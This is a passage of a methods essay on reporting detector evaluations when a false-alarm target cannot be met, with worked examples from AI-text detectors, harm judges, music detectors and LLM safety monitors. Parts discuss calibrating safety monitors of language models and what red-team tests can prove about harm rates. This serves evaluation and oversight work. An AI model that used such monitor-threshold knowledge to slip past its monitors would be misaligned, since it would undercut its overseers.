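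Evaluators also need to say which cells a feasibility rate covers. In Jiang and colleagues' study, correct answers are too rare for the target to be reachable in 7 of 29 cells. Of the other 22, only 15 have a measurable result, and the original models' own confidence scores reach the target in 10 of those. The feasibility rate is therefore 34% of all cells, 45% of those where the target is possible in principle, or 67% of those with a measurable result. The first figure matters most to someone who needs the target met everywhere, while the last describes how the confidence scores performed where the study could test them.

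### When leaving cells out does no harm

Leaving a cell out of the average is safe if it is missing for a reason unrelated to how the system performs, such as a corrupted file, a service that was offline on the day of the test, or a dataset the evaluator could not afford to run. A cost limit can still bias the average if it excludes the longest or hardest inputs.

Averaging only the results that reach the target also leaves the ranking unchanged if no system can reach the target on a dataset and the evaluator removes that dataset for all of them, because every system would have received the same failure score there. But the averages rise. If 2 of 10 datasets are unreachable for everyone, leaving them out instead of counting them as zero multiplies every average recall by 1.25, which could mislead a reader who wants to know how well the detectors work.

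When rates lie between 0 and 1, leaving out missing cells changes their average by at most 1 − p, the share of cells that are missing. One missing cell in 50 therefore changes the average by at most two percentage points. An evaluator can ignore a change that small when comparing systems ten points apart, but it could reverse the ranking of systems one point apart.

Some operators will use a detector only on the kinds of text where it can meet the limit. If a company checks Reddit posts with ZeroGPT and sends recipes to another detector, it has no reason to count ZeroGPT's failure on recipes. An average of only the results that meet the limit suits that company, as long as it can tell before deployment which kinds of text ZeroGPT handles within the limit.

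## Reporting infeasibility as a result in its own right

A company that uses ZeroGPT only in domains where it can keep false alarms to 5% needs to know which domains to exclude. An infeasibility flag shows this, whereas an average hides it. The evaluator marks news, Wikipedia and recipes as "unreachable" after looking for a usable threshold in each and finding none.

For many readers, the most important result is that a detector cannot meet the target. A team whose reviewers can handle false alarms on at most 1% of harmless conversations must find out whether a detector can stay within that rate before asking how much it catches. The five-score judge cannot stay within it, so the team can drop the judge or ask its developer for finer scores. The team could not learn this from a blank, a zero or 60% in the table.

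Reporting only that a system cannot reach a target leaves out how far it misses. The judge exceeds its limit by three percentage points, while ZeroGPT exceeds its limit by 47 on recipes. An infeasibility flag therefore needs an accompanying record of the size of the miss.

### What the record contains

Here is a full record for the judge at the 1% limit, with the 5% limit for comparison.

| Field | FPR ≤ 1% | FPR ≤ 5% |
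|---|---|---|
| Status | Unreachable | Reached |
| Reason | 4 of 100 benign prompts share the top score | – |
| Closest point within the limit | Flag nothing: FPR 0%, recall 0% | Threshold 5: FPR 4%, recall 60% |
| Closest point beyond the limit | Threshold 5: FPR 4%, recall 60% | Threshold 4: FPR 10%, recall 80% |
| FPR and recall in the test | None, as there is no threshold to test | 4% (4 of 100), 60% (12 of 20) |
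| Test data | 20 harmful, 100 benign | 20 harmful, 100 benign |
| Data for choosing the threshold | The same 120 prompts, every score tried | The same 120 prompts, every score tried |

A reader can use the record in the first column to work out the results under the other three practices, but could not reconstruct the record from any one of those three entries. The fallback result is the closest point beyond the limit, the failure score is the closest point within it, and the reader can get a feasible-only average by filtering on the status.

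The reason a detector cannot reach a target matters because two detectors can fail in the same way and need different repairs. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) compared four detectors of AI-generated music, choosing each threshold on a calibration set (data reserved for that purpose) to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. CLAM could meet that limit only with a threshold above its maximum score of 1.0, so it flagged nothing. The calibration set has 45 human-made tracks and the limit allows two false alarms, so at least three of those tracks must have received CLAM's maximum score.

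This looks like the judge's problem, but CLAM also had an AUROC of 0.284 on the test data, which means it usually scored human-made music higher than AI-generated music. Finer scores might fix the judge, but they would do little for CLAM.

The last row of the record notes where the threshold came from. Without that note, a status of "reached" would be misleading for a detector from the streaming company Deezer, which met the 5% limit on Oh's calibration data but had an FPR of 7.2% on the test data. The rate was 2.0% on human-made tracks from one archive and 21.1% on a set of difficult ones from the web.

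For an infeasible cell, the evaluator should enter "none" as the threshold. Oh's main table lists CLAM's threshold as 1.0000, but the actual value is just above 1.0 and was rounded. An operator who entered 1.0000 in a system that flags scores at or above the threshold would flag every track with the top score.

### A detector that fails at 0.5% and does well at 1%

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors of AI-written text on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from each of four language models. They argue that whoever sets the policy should first cap the FPR and then compare how many AI texts each detector misses under that cap. They used five caps, from 0.01% to 10%, and reported the FPR and miss rate at each. The results at the three strictest caps, converted to recall, are shown below as ranges across the four language models.

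| Detector | FPR ≤ 0.01% | FPR ≤ 0.5% | FPR ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.9–99.05% | 99.65–99.9% | 99.7–99.95% |
| OriginalityAI | 48.7–92.5% | 77.0–99.2% | 86.3–99.6% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 97.1–99.8% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 0.15–0.35% | 0.25–0.55% |

GPTZero's recall rises from zero to nearly 100% between the second and third caps. Its FPR was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it behaves almost like a yes-or-no system. It can meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing, and Jabarian and Imas list it there with an FPR of zero and a miss rate of 100%.

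That score records a failure without flagging that GPTZero cannot meet the cap, and it puts GPTZero below RoBERTa, an old open-source model that misses over 99% of AI texts under the same cap. It also makes GPTZero look like a worse case of OriginalityAI's problem, since Jabarian and Imas conclude that strict caps degrade both. OriginalityAI loses recall as the cap tightens, whereas GPTZero's only usable operating point exceeds the cap by about a fifth of a percentage point. Reporting GPTZero's result as "Unreachable, lowest usable FPR 0.71%" would have made the difference clear.

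The first column also includes entries that exceed its 0.01% FPR cap. With 1,992 human passages, a single false alarm is an FPR of 0.05%, so the cap allows none. Pangram, OriginalityAI and RoBERTa are all listed at 0.05%, five times the cap, so their entries are fallback results. GPTZero's entry is a failure score.

### Keeping failed runs in the count

A system can also produce no result because the run failed. Failed runs need a separate status because nobody knows what the system would have scored, so they don't show that the target is unreachable.

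Oh sent 579 test tracks to each music detector. ArtifactNet, the most accurate of the four, returned no valid score for 17 of them. Oh computed the main results for all four detectors on the other 562 tracks. Oh separately reported coverage, the share of all 579 tracks that received a valid score, which was 97.1% for ArtifactNet and 100% for the rest. Oh then recalculated the results with every failure counted as an error.

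In that second calculation, ArtifactNet's recall stayed at 86.5% and its FPR rose from 2.9% to 13.5%, which is possible only if all 17 failures were human-made tracks. An operator who holds back every track without a score would therefore inconvenience far more musicians than readers would expect from the 2.9% figure. If the operator let those tracks through instead, the FPR would be about 2.6%. Readers could not learn this from the coverage figure alone, because it combines human-made and AI-generated tracks.

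The software splits each track into seven chunks, some of which gave invalid numbers. Oh accepted a track if at least four chunks were valid, and also published results under a rule that required all seven. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and 1 − FPR.

| Chunks required | Tracks scored | Balanced accuracy on scored tracks | With failures as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 562 | 0.918 | 0.865 |
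| All seven | 467 | 0.932 | 0.710 |

On the scored tracks alone, the detector seems to improve when it fails more often.

*PREF-Gate* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports failed runs by cause. Liu and colleagues planned 195 runs to compare 13 fraud detection methods on five random splits of each of three datasets, and 185 succeeded. Five runs failed because they could not adapt PC-GNN to the TFinance dataset without changing how the method works. The other five, also on TFinance, failed because PMP needed more than the 14 GiB of memory available. A larger machine might fix the PMP failures but not the PC-GNN ones. Liu and colleagues did not estimate the missing results, and they limited their claim of first place to the completed runs.

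That limit affects only ten of 195 runs, but it matters more than that small share because the missing runs are for PMP, one of the strongest published methods, on TFinance, where the comparison is closest. Liu and colleagues' method leads on all three datasets, but its lead over the five published methods it was compared with is smallest on TFinance. PMP was the best of those five on one of the other datasets and within 0.001 of the best on the other.

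### Ruling out a target by counting

Sometimes an evaluator can establish infeasibility without trying any threshold. In their study of rare diseases, Jiang and colleagues do so by turning the earlier limit on precision into a test. To endorse a share c of its diagnoses (the coverage) with accuracy of at least τ, a model must name the right disease first in a share p of all cases, where

p ≥ τc.

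For 50% accuracy at 10% coverage, p must be at least 5%. If p is lower, no confidence score can meet the target, and the developer needs a more accurate model, a longer list of candidate diagnoses or a lower target.

Jiang and colleagues applied this test to 29 combinations of a system and a group of cases. In 21 of them, the system was right often enough (p of at least 10%) that counting ruled out no accuracy target. Counting could rule out targets in the other eight, and it ruled out the 50% target in seven of those. With the measured results added, the 29 combinations divide as follows.

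| Status at 50% accuracy and 10% coverage | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ruled out by counting | 7 |
| Possible, but tied scores prevent the system from selecting a tenth of cases | 7 |
| Possible and measured, but missed | 5 |
| Reached | 10 |

A two-way split into "reached" and "not reached" would put 19 cells under "not reached", though they need different work. The first seven need better diagnoses, and the next seven need finer scores. The five that missed might reach the target with a different confidence score.

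The seven cells in the first row are also weaker observations than they look. The model's confidence score selected a tenth of the cases in only one of them. In two it could make no selection, and in four it selected so few cases that the count alone no longer ruled out 50% accuracy. At 10% coverage, the count rules out 50% accuracy in all seven cells, but only one is a measured failure at that coverage, as Jiang and colleagues openly report.

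Passing the test is little evidence that a system can reach the target. Llama-3.1-8B is right in 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, which is enough correct answers for perfect accuracy at a coverage of 2% or 3%, but its measured accuracy at those coverages was about 11%.

Whether a target is judged out of reach also depends on how success is defined. If the right diagnosis can appear anywhere in a model's top five, the count rules out four of the eight small models that Jiang and colleagues tested, instead of all eight. One of those four, BioMistral-7B, gave only one diagnosis in 90% of cases, so the looser definition made almost no difference to its result. A record that gives the target as "50% accuracy" is incomplete unless it also defines success.

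### Ranking by feasibility rate

A leaderboard has to sort its entries, but a status such as "infeasible" gives it no number to sort by. An evaluator could sort first by feasibility rate, the share of domains in which a system meets the limit, and use average recall to separate systems with the same rate. ZeroGPT's headline result would then be that it meets the limit in 5 of 8 domains.

This ordering places system A behind system B, removing the advantage A gained from omission. It works less well on Dugan and colleagues' results. The first row below uses their published averages, and the other rows apply different rules to their per-domain results.

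| Rule for ordering 12 detectors | FastDetectGPT | ZeroGPT | LLMDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall, as published | 3rd | 7th | 12th |
| Average recall, with zeros for ZeroGPT's three infeasible domains | 3rd | 11th | 12th |
| Feasibility rate first, then recall | 3rd | 12th | 11th |
| The same, if FastDetectGPT's 5.9% FPR on poetry counts as a miss | 11th | 12th | 10th |
| Number of domains with at least 50% recall within the limit, then recall | 3rd | 10th | 12th |

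LLMDet overtakes ZeroGPT in the third row because it can meet the limit everywhere, even though its recall is much lower. LLMDet's recall is 18.0% on abstracts and 39.6% on Reddit posts, compared with 60.3% and 65.1% for ZeroGPT. In the fourth row, FastDetectGPT drops eight places because it narrowly misses the limit on poetry alone.

The rule is also easy to exploit. A program that flags one input in 200 at random will stay within a 1% FPR limit on almost any large dataset, with a recall of about 0.5%. That program would outrank a detector that catches 95% of harmful inputs on nine datasets and has no usable threshold on the tenth.

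Requiring a minimum recall as well as a maximum FPR prevents this, as in the last row. ZeroGPT then qualifies in four or five domains and LLMDet in none. ZeroGPT's count depends on its recall on books at a threshold that meets the FPR limit, which is unpublished. The evaluator must also justify the chosen minimum recall.

Sorting by feasibility rate suits a buyer who needs one detector that stays within the limit on every kind of text. A general leaderboard is better sorted by an average that includes failure scores, with the feasibility rate shown beside it.

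### How flags get lost

Dugan and colleagues marked ZeroGPT with an asterisk in their tables of results by domain, by language model and by decoding strategy. Their full table of adversarial attacks has the same "FPR=5%" label but no asterisk. For one of those attacks, which swaps letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, ZeroGPT has the highest recall of the twelve detectors at 82.4%, 16 points above second-place GPTZero. A reader who saw only that table would think ZeroGPT was the most robust detector against this attack, and would not learn that its thresholds flag between 29% and 52% of human texts in three domains.

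Flags can also be unclear or missing in results tables. In Liu and colleagues' tables, PC-GNN and PMP both have "N/A" on TFinance, so a reader must check the list of runs to learn that one of them ran out of memory. Oh explains CLAM's missing threshold in the text, but the tables show only zeros, including a 95% confidence interval for recall of 0.000 to 0.000. The interval has no width because a rule that flags nothing has zero recall in any sample, but a reader could mistake it for a very precise measurement.

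An evaluator can keep the flag from getting lost by storing it in the results file, with one column for the status and another for the reason. The recall column should stay empty when the status is "unreachable". If a program generates every table from that file, nobody has to remember to add an asterisk. But many programs skip empty values when they compute an average, which brings back the bias from omission, so the program should stop with an error unless the evaluator has specified how to treat them.

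### Near misses and tolerances

A feasibility status depends on a strict cutoff. A detector with an FPR of 5.1% fails a 5% limit just as one with 52% does, although a miss of 0.1 percentage points would make no difference to most operators. Dugan and colleagues' 96 combinations of detector and domain show how much the cutoff matters.

| Highest FPR accepted, as printed | Combinations over the limit | Detectors affected |
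|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 11 | 5 |
| 5.1% | 7 | 3 |
| 6.0% | 4 | 1 (ZeroGPT) |

A tolerance of one percentage point would let every detector except ZeroGPT pass, but most of these misses result from the threshold search and don't need one. For seven of the eleven, including all four at 5.1%, another table in the same paper lists a threshold that keeps the detector within 5%. Three of the other four are ZeroGPT's infeasible domains. The last is FastDetectGPT on poetry, where the published thresholds don't show whether the detector can stay within 5%.

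Tolerances make more sense when one case decides whether a system meets the limit. Jabarian and Imas report Pangram's false positive rate under the 0.5% cap as 0.0050, which for 1,992 passages suggests ten false positives, or 0.502%, when nine would have complied. A tolerance of one false positive would make this result compliant, but under their 0.01% cap it would allow five times the permitted rate. A fixed margin in percentage points is also inconsistent, since half a point is a tenth of a 5% limit but half of a 1% limit. A margin set as a share of the limit, such as a tenth, stays proportional as limits change.

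Any tolerance also creates a new cutoff, such as passing a system at 5.5% but failing one at 5.6%. If the evaluator applies the tolerance only to systems that narrowly miss 5%, their recall is measured at a looser setting than that of systems held to 5%. This rewards overshooting, as the fallback does, though on a smaller scale. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing every system's threshold at 5.5%, which makes 5.5% the new limit. Alternatively, the evaluator can mark near misses as "within tolerance", report their actual FPR, and rank systems by the strict results.

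The evaluator must fix the margin before seeing the scores, or they will tend to widen it until a favoured system falls within it. Oh's rule about valid chunks is a good model. Oh set it before analysing the test data and published the stricter version alongside it, so readers can see how much difference the leniency made.

### Targets chosen after the results

An evaluator who has seen the scores can also choose a target that produces a flag. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero fails completely at a cap of 0.5%, but at 1% it comes within three percentage points of Pangram on all four language models. Someone who wanted to promote Pangram could report only the 0.5% cap, and GPTZero's maker could report only the 1% cap. Jabarian and Imas published results for all five caps, so readers can see how much the comparison depends on which cap is chosen.

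The number of systems that cannot reach a target also depends on where the target is set. Of Jiang and colleagues' eight small models, none can reach 50% accuracy on a tenth of ultra-rare cases, five cannot reach 40%, and four cannot reach 20%.

Declaring the target in advance prevents the crudest version of this, but it protects less when the systems are already well known. Anyone who has read that GPTZero's FPR is 0.71% can declare a 0.5% limit before the evaluation, knowing that GPTZero will miss it. A target based on the intended use is harder to manipulate. If the evaluator derives the limit from how many flags reviewers can read in a day, as Pramod and colleagues do, outsiders can check the calculation.

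Publishing every operating point gives readers the most protection, because they can then apply their own targets. This takes little space for a coarse detector such as the five-score judge, which needs only six rows of counts. For a detector with thousands of distinct scores, the full list can go in a file and be shown on a graph, with points instead of a continuous line wherever the gaps are large enough to matter. A declared target is still necessary, because without one, readers can each pick the point on the curve that suits their argument and choose different winners from the same graph.

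## Unreachable, or only not demonstrated

The record for the five-score judge lists a 1% limit as unreachable and a 5% limit as reached. Both entries are based on the same 100 benign prompts, four of which got the top score. If only one prompt in a different sample of 100 had got the top score, the 1% limit would have looked reachable, and if seven had, the 5% limit would have looked unreachable.

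Tied scores and earlier filters can make a target permanently unreachable, but a small or unlucky test can also make a reachable target look unreachable. An evaluator who writes that a system "cannot" reach a target is making a claim about benign inputs in general, and needs to test enough of them to support it.

### What a test without false alarms shows

With n benign cases, the smallest nonzero FPR a test can measure is 1/n. On 100 prompts that is 1%, so a detector can meet a 0.5% limit only by raising no false alarms. Even that result is weak evidence that its true FPR is within the limit, because a detector with a true FPR of 1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 benign prompts.

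If the true FPR is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To show that the FPR is at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the evaluator needs a test that a detector above the limit would pass cleanly with a probability of at most δ:

(1 − α)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

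At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), showing that the false alarm rate is below 5% requires 59 benign cases with no false alarms. A 1% limit requires 299 such cases, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. For the 1% limit, one false alarm raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the FPR after a clean test, 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence this is roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. If a model produces none in response to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%.

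In 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran three detectors of AI-written text on 495 human passages. Two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, raised no false alarms at their default settings. The 95% upper bound on each one's false alarm rate is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/495), or about 0.6%. This is enough to show that they meet a 1% limit, but showing that they meet a 0.5% limit would require 598 human passages with no false alarms.

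Even the 0.6% bound is optimistic, because the passages came from 99 authors, five from each, and Epoch AI notes that they are not fully independent. If a detector's result depended entirely on the author, the test would contain only 99 independent cases and the bound would be 3.0%. The bound is also higher for any single genre. For the 165 fiction passages, it is 1.8% even if all are independent, so the test cannot show that either detector's false alarm rate on fiction is at most 1%. Genre clearly matters for the third detector, Originality.ai, which raised 16 of its 19 false alarms on fiction.

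Some researchers replace a measured zero with a floor of 1/n, where n is the sample size. Shire and Kim do this when they divide a probe's false positive rate after a model update by its rate before the update, since a zero in the denominator would leave the ratio undefined. The floor is neither a measurement nor an upper bound. For no false positives in 2,000 prompts, the floor is 0.05% and the 95% upper bound is 0.15%. A results table should therefore print "0 of 2,000", and the floor should be used only to calculate the ratio.

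The floor could also hide an infeasible cell. If no score meets the 1% target, Shire and Kim set the threshold to infinity, so the probe flags nothing before or after the update. The floor would then raise both rates to the same value, giving a ratio of 1, which their rule classes as undamaged.

### Methods that can find no threshold

The problem is worse when the evaluator chooses the threshold on the test data instead of fixing it beforehand. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and for each chose the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR within 5%. When a detector has finely graded scores and the evaluator leaves no margin, a claim that the target was reached has little better than an even chance of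 being correct.

Their alternative belongs to Neyman-Pearson classification, which keeps one error rate under a limit with high probability and then makes the other as low as it can. For a detector of harm, it works as follows:

1. Train the detector, and set aside n benign cases that played no part in the training.
2. Score those cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Each score is a candidate threshold, and the detector flags whatever scores above it.
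3. For the k-th score, calculate an upper bound on the probability that the true FPR exceeds α: v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed from j = k to n.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which v(k) is at most δ.

The strictest candidate is the highest benign score, and for it the sum reduces to (1 − α)^n. If even this exceeds δ, no candidate qualifies, which leads to the same minimum sample as before. Tong and colleagues give 59 cases for α = δ = 0.05. (Their paper also lists 45 and 29 for two looser settings, but has them the wrong way round. A 5% limit at 90% confidence needs 45, and a 10% limit at 95% confidence needs 29.)

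With 100 benign prompts and a 5% limit, this method allows one false alarm. The five-score judge raises four false alarms even at its strictest usable threshold, so none of its usable thresholds qualifies.

Tong and colleagues limit their claim to their own method. Below the minimum sample, control "cannot be achieved, at least by this order statistic approach", and a user without more data must accept a higher α or a higher δ. For a study of mesothelioma, a cancer, with 31 patients where the method needs 59, *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) removes the minimum by assuming that the data follow a particular statistical model. The guarantee then depends on the model being right, and 31 patients provide little data for checking it.

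*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that the true error rate exceeds the limit. The method computes a p-value from the calibration data and returns every candidate whose null hypothesis it rejects. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the returned thresholds have true error rates within the limit.

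Testing many candidate thresholds raises the chance of a false pass, so the method must correct for the number tested. The simplest correction divides δ by that number. With 100 candidates and a 1% limit, even a threshold with no errors on the benign cases then needs 757 of those cases to pass, instead of 299. No correction is needed if the evaluator tests the thresholds from strictest to most lenient and stops at the first failure.

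When no candidate passes, the method returns an empty set instead of a threshold. This can happen even when a suitable threshold exists, as a simulation in the paper shows. The true error rate was below the 10% limit at some thresholds, and using the measured rate alone gave a threshold of 0.61. But with 5,000 data points, the results table lists an empty set for methods that carry a guarantee, because the data were not enough to certify any threshold.

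Conformal risk control needs less data because it promises less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the error rate on average over possible calibration sets, so an individual set can still yield a threshold that breaks the limit. For false alarms, a threshold with k false alarms in n benign cases qualifies if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With no false alarms, this requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, or 99 cases for a 1% limit.

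| FPR limit | Fewest benign cases, conformal risk control | Fewest benign cases, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The two kinds of guarantee can lead to different conclusions about the same result. For the five-score judge, (4 + 1)/(100 + 1) is 4.95%, so conformal risk control accepts the top-score threshold at a 5% limit, while Neyman-Pearson classification rejects it. An evaluator who reports a result as "guaranteed" must therefore specify which guarantee applies.

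If no threshold qualifies, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the most cautious setting available and assume that it is within the limit. If the limit is on false alarms, that setting flags nothing. The user still gets a threshold, with no warning that the search failed. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids this situation because its theorem requires a large enough sample.

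### What an abstention can mean

Newer methods report the failure openly, but often word it too strongly. Both *LEC* (2025) and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) choose which of a model's answers to release while limiting the share of wrong ones. If no threshold passes on the calibration data, they declare the requested limit "infeasible" and release nothing. This would happen if the model were wrong too often, but it would also happen with a good model if there were only ten calibration cases.

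A system can also satisfy the guarantee simply by abstaining. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which turns written requirements into control programs, notes that limiting the error rate does not ensure that the system often produces an output.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply these ideas to a monitor that scores the safety of a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm if the score drops below a threshold. They set the threshold either by conformal risk control or with an upper confidence bound. On mathematical problems, both methods kept false alarms within the limit, and conformal risk control, which is less strict, caught more wrong solutions. While keeping to the limit, the monitor caught nearly all the harmful responses in one dataset but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another.

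The paper defines the threshold as the largest one that qualifies and gives no rule for when none does. This is unlikely to matter at the limits it lists, which run from 5% to 50%. A 1% limit at 95% confidence would need 299 correct solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solves 90% of the problems, so it would need about 330 to produce them, but Mistral-7B solves 26% and would need about 1,150. If the operator limited missed errors instead, they would need 299 wrong solutions, which would take about 400 problems for Mistral-7B and 3,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

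In practice, it is hard to tell how often an abstention reflects a lack of data, because nobody knows the true error rates. In a simulation, they are known. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) studies a ride-hailing company that pays drivers to serve certain zones. The incentives can draw drivers away from neighbouring zones, so the company sets a "guardrail", a limit on how many trips the zones with the longest waits may lose. The method considers 8 to 16 plans and computes a lower confidence bound on each plan's effect on those zones. Among the plans whose bound meets the guardrail, it picks the one with the highest estimated gain. If none does, it abstains and changes nothing.

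Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulator built from 3.1 million New York trips. In the scenario where only the underserved zones lose trips to their neighbours, it abstained in 76% of runs with one month of data. Abstentions fell steadily with more data.

| Simulated data | Runs in which the method abstained | Unsafe plans selected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% | 2 in 4,800 runs |
| 6 months | 26% | 2 in 4,800 runs |
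| 1 year | 12% | 0 in 480 runs |
| 2 years | 4% | 0 in 480 runs |

At six months, two of the 3,571 plans the method selected (0.06%) were unsafe. A rule that relied on the point estimates abstained in under 2% of runs, but 16% of its selections were unsafe.

Kim and colleagues also ran a rule that knew the true effects. At six months it found no safe plan worth adopting in only 0.8% of runs, so in nearly all of the method's abstentions a good plan existed but the method could not show from the data that it was safe. In a second scenario, where every zone could lose trips, the same rule found no such plan in 35% of runs and the method abstained in 43%, so most of those abstentions may have been unavoidable. Someone who saw only the abstention rates could not tell the two scenarios apart.

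A low overall error rate is also less reassuring when a method abstains often. Kim and colleagues aim to select an unsafe plan in at most 5% of all runs. If the method abstains in 76% of runs, unsafe plans could make up 21% of its selections and it would still meet that target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a system is wrong 40% of the time and the limit is 20%. About once in 27,000 tries, the system gets all 20 test cases right, so the upper bound on its error rate is 13.9% and it passes. It is still wrong 40% of the time afterwards, and abstaining in all the other tries does not help the people who then rely on it.

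The guarantees depend on their assumptions too. When Kim and colleagues made the simulated losses depend on trip flows that their method ignored, 1,286 of its 2,300 selections were unsafe.

### Failure or missing data

A strict evaluator scores "not demonstrated" as a failure. An operator who deploys a monitor has to deal with its false alarms, so whoever wants it deployed should have to prove that it meets the limit. A more lenient rule would also give developers a reason to run small tests. A detector with a true FPR of 3% has a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 50 benign cases, and if it does raise one, its developer could say that the sample was too small to count.

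Lenient evaluators treat the same result as missing data, because a failure score would penalize the detector for the evaluator's choice of test. The competition that used RAID had 200 human texts per domain. Even a perfect detector could not be shown to have a 1% FPR in any one domain, since zero false alarms in 200 texts gives an upper bound of 1.5%. Under the strict rule, every entrant would get zero recall at that limit. Adding 99 texts to each domain could raise a detector's recall from zero to 95% without any change to the detector.

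The lenient position is convincing when the test is too small for any detector to pass. It is weaker when some detectors pass and others don't. On 300 benign cases with a 1% limit, a detector with no false alarms passes, while one with one to six false alarms is in doubt. Dropping the doubtful cells would remove results partly because of how the detectors performed, which would bring back the bias of a feasible-only average.

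Much of the dispute comes from using the same table for deployment decisions and rankings. The strict rule is right for deployment, because not knowing whether a monitor reaches the target is a good reason to withhold it or keep testing it. In a ranking, the evaluator can drop a dataset that is too small to show whether any system reaches the target, and otherwise keep the measured results, marked as uncertain. The claim that a system cannot reach a target needs separate evidence, and a strict evaluator who writes "unreachable" after 50 cases has no more support for that claim than a developer has for writing "reached".

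More benign data often shows whether a target is unreachable or only not demonstrated, and ordinary harmless traffic is plentiful. But the closer a detector's false positive rate is to the limit, the more data is needed. If the five-score judge kept flagging 4% of benign prompts at its top score, the evaluator would need about 1,350 benign prompts to show that it meets a 5% limit.

### Three statuses and a test to assign them

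An evaluator can separate these cases with a lower and an upper bound on the true FPR. Suppose a threshold raises k false alarms in n benign cases. The upper bound U is the rate at which k or fewer false alarms would have a 5% chance, and the lower bound L is the rate at which k or more would have a 5% chance. These are the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds, which most statistics software can compute. The target then gets one of three statuses:

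- **Met:** U is at or below the limit for some usable threshold. The evaluator must have fixed that threshold in advance or reached it by testing downwards from the strictest.
- **Shown unreachable:** L is above the limit at the strictest usable threshold. Every lower threshold flags at least as many benign cases, so this rules them all out.
- **Undetermined:** neither condition holds.

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a method for deciding when to trust an image classifier, already uses the first half of this test. A threshold is eligible only if its upper bound is within the limit and it accepts at least 20 calibration images. The 20-image minimum excludes thresholds that accept almost nothing.

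The table applies the test to earlier examples. ZeroGPT's count assumes 100 human-written recipes.

| Detector | False alarms | L to U | FPR limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-score judge | 4 of 100 | 1.4% to 8.9% | 1% | Shown unreachable |
| Five-score judge | 4 of 100 | 1.4% to 8.9% | 5% | Undetermined |
| Five-score judge | 4 of 100 | 1.4% to 8.9% | 10% | Met |
| ZeroGPT on recipes | 52 of 100 | 43% to 61% | 5% | Shown unreachable |
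| GPTZero, Jabarian and Imas | about 14 of 1,992 | 0.4% to 1.1% | 0.5% | Undetermined |
| GPTZero, Jabarian and Imas | about 14 of 1,992 | 0.4% to 1.1% | 1% | Undetermined |
| GPTZero, Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0% to 0.6% | 1% | Met, if passages are independent |

The judge's "unreachable" result at 1% still holds, but it would have been undetermined with three false alarms instead of four. Its "reached" result at 5% no longer holds. At 10%, the judge meets the limit at its top-score threshold, with 60% recall. The next threshold has a measured FPR of exactly 10%, but it does not qualify because its upper bound is about 16%.

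GPTZero's result changes the most. Jabarian and Imas's 0.5% and 1% caps both lie between the bounds on its false positive rate, so their test does not establish whether the true rate is above or below either cap. The 0.5% cap was unreachable for GPTZero on the 1,992 passages tested, but the test does not prove that it is unreachable on human writing in general.

An evaluator can report a target as "shown unreachable" only if they know which threshold is strictest. This is easy to identify for a judge with five scores or a detector that answers yes or no. If a detector gives thousands of distinct scores, a threshold higher than any used in the test might raise fewer false alarms and still catch something. For such detectors, missing the target usually means the result is "undetermined", unless the score has a maximum and too many benign cases receive it.

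Recall targets work the same way, with harmful cases in place of benign ones. Demonstrating 95% recall requires at least 59 harmful cases, even if the detector catches all of them, and the judge's test had only 20. The judge caught 60% of those at the top score, but its true recall there could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

Evaluators can work out before a test which statuses are possible. With fewer than 299 benign cases, no detector can earn "met" at a 1% limit and 95% confidence, so the evaluator should collect more cases, loosen the limit or pool datasets. Even these steps may not be enough for very rare harms. Kaur asks when a benchmark that finds no harm can at least halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. With 100,000 prompts, it cannot halve those odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000.

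For such harms, Kaur recommends tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones more sharply. If a red-team campaign would elicit the harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one campaign that fails to elicit it is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm rate of one in a thousand.

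## How medicine, biometrics and algorithm testing report missing results

Doctors, biometrics laboratories and organisers of solver competitions also have to decide how to record a test that gives no usable result. They have written rules for this, and their published results show how much each rule can change a comparison.

### Scans that nobody can read

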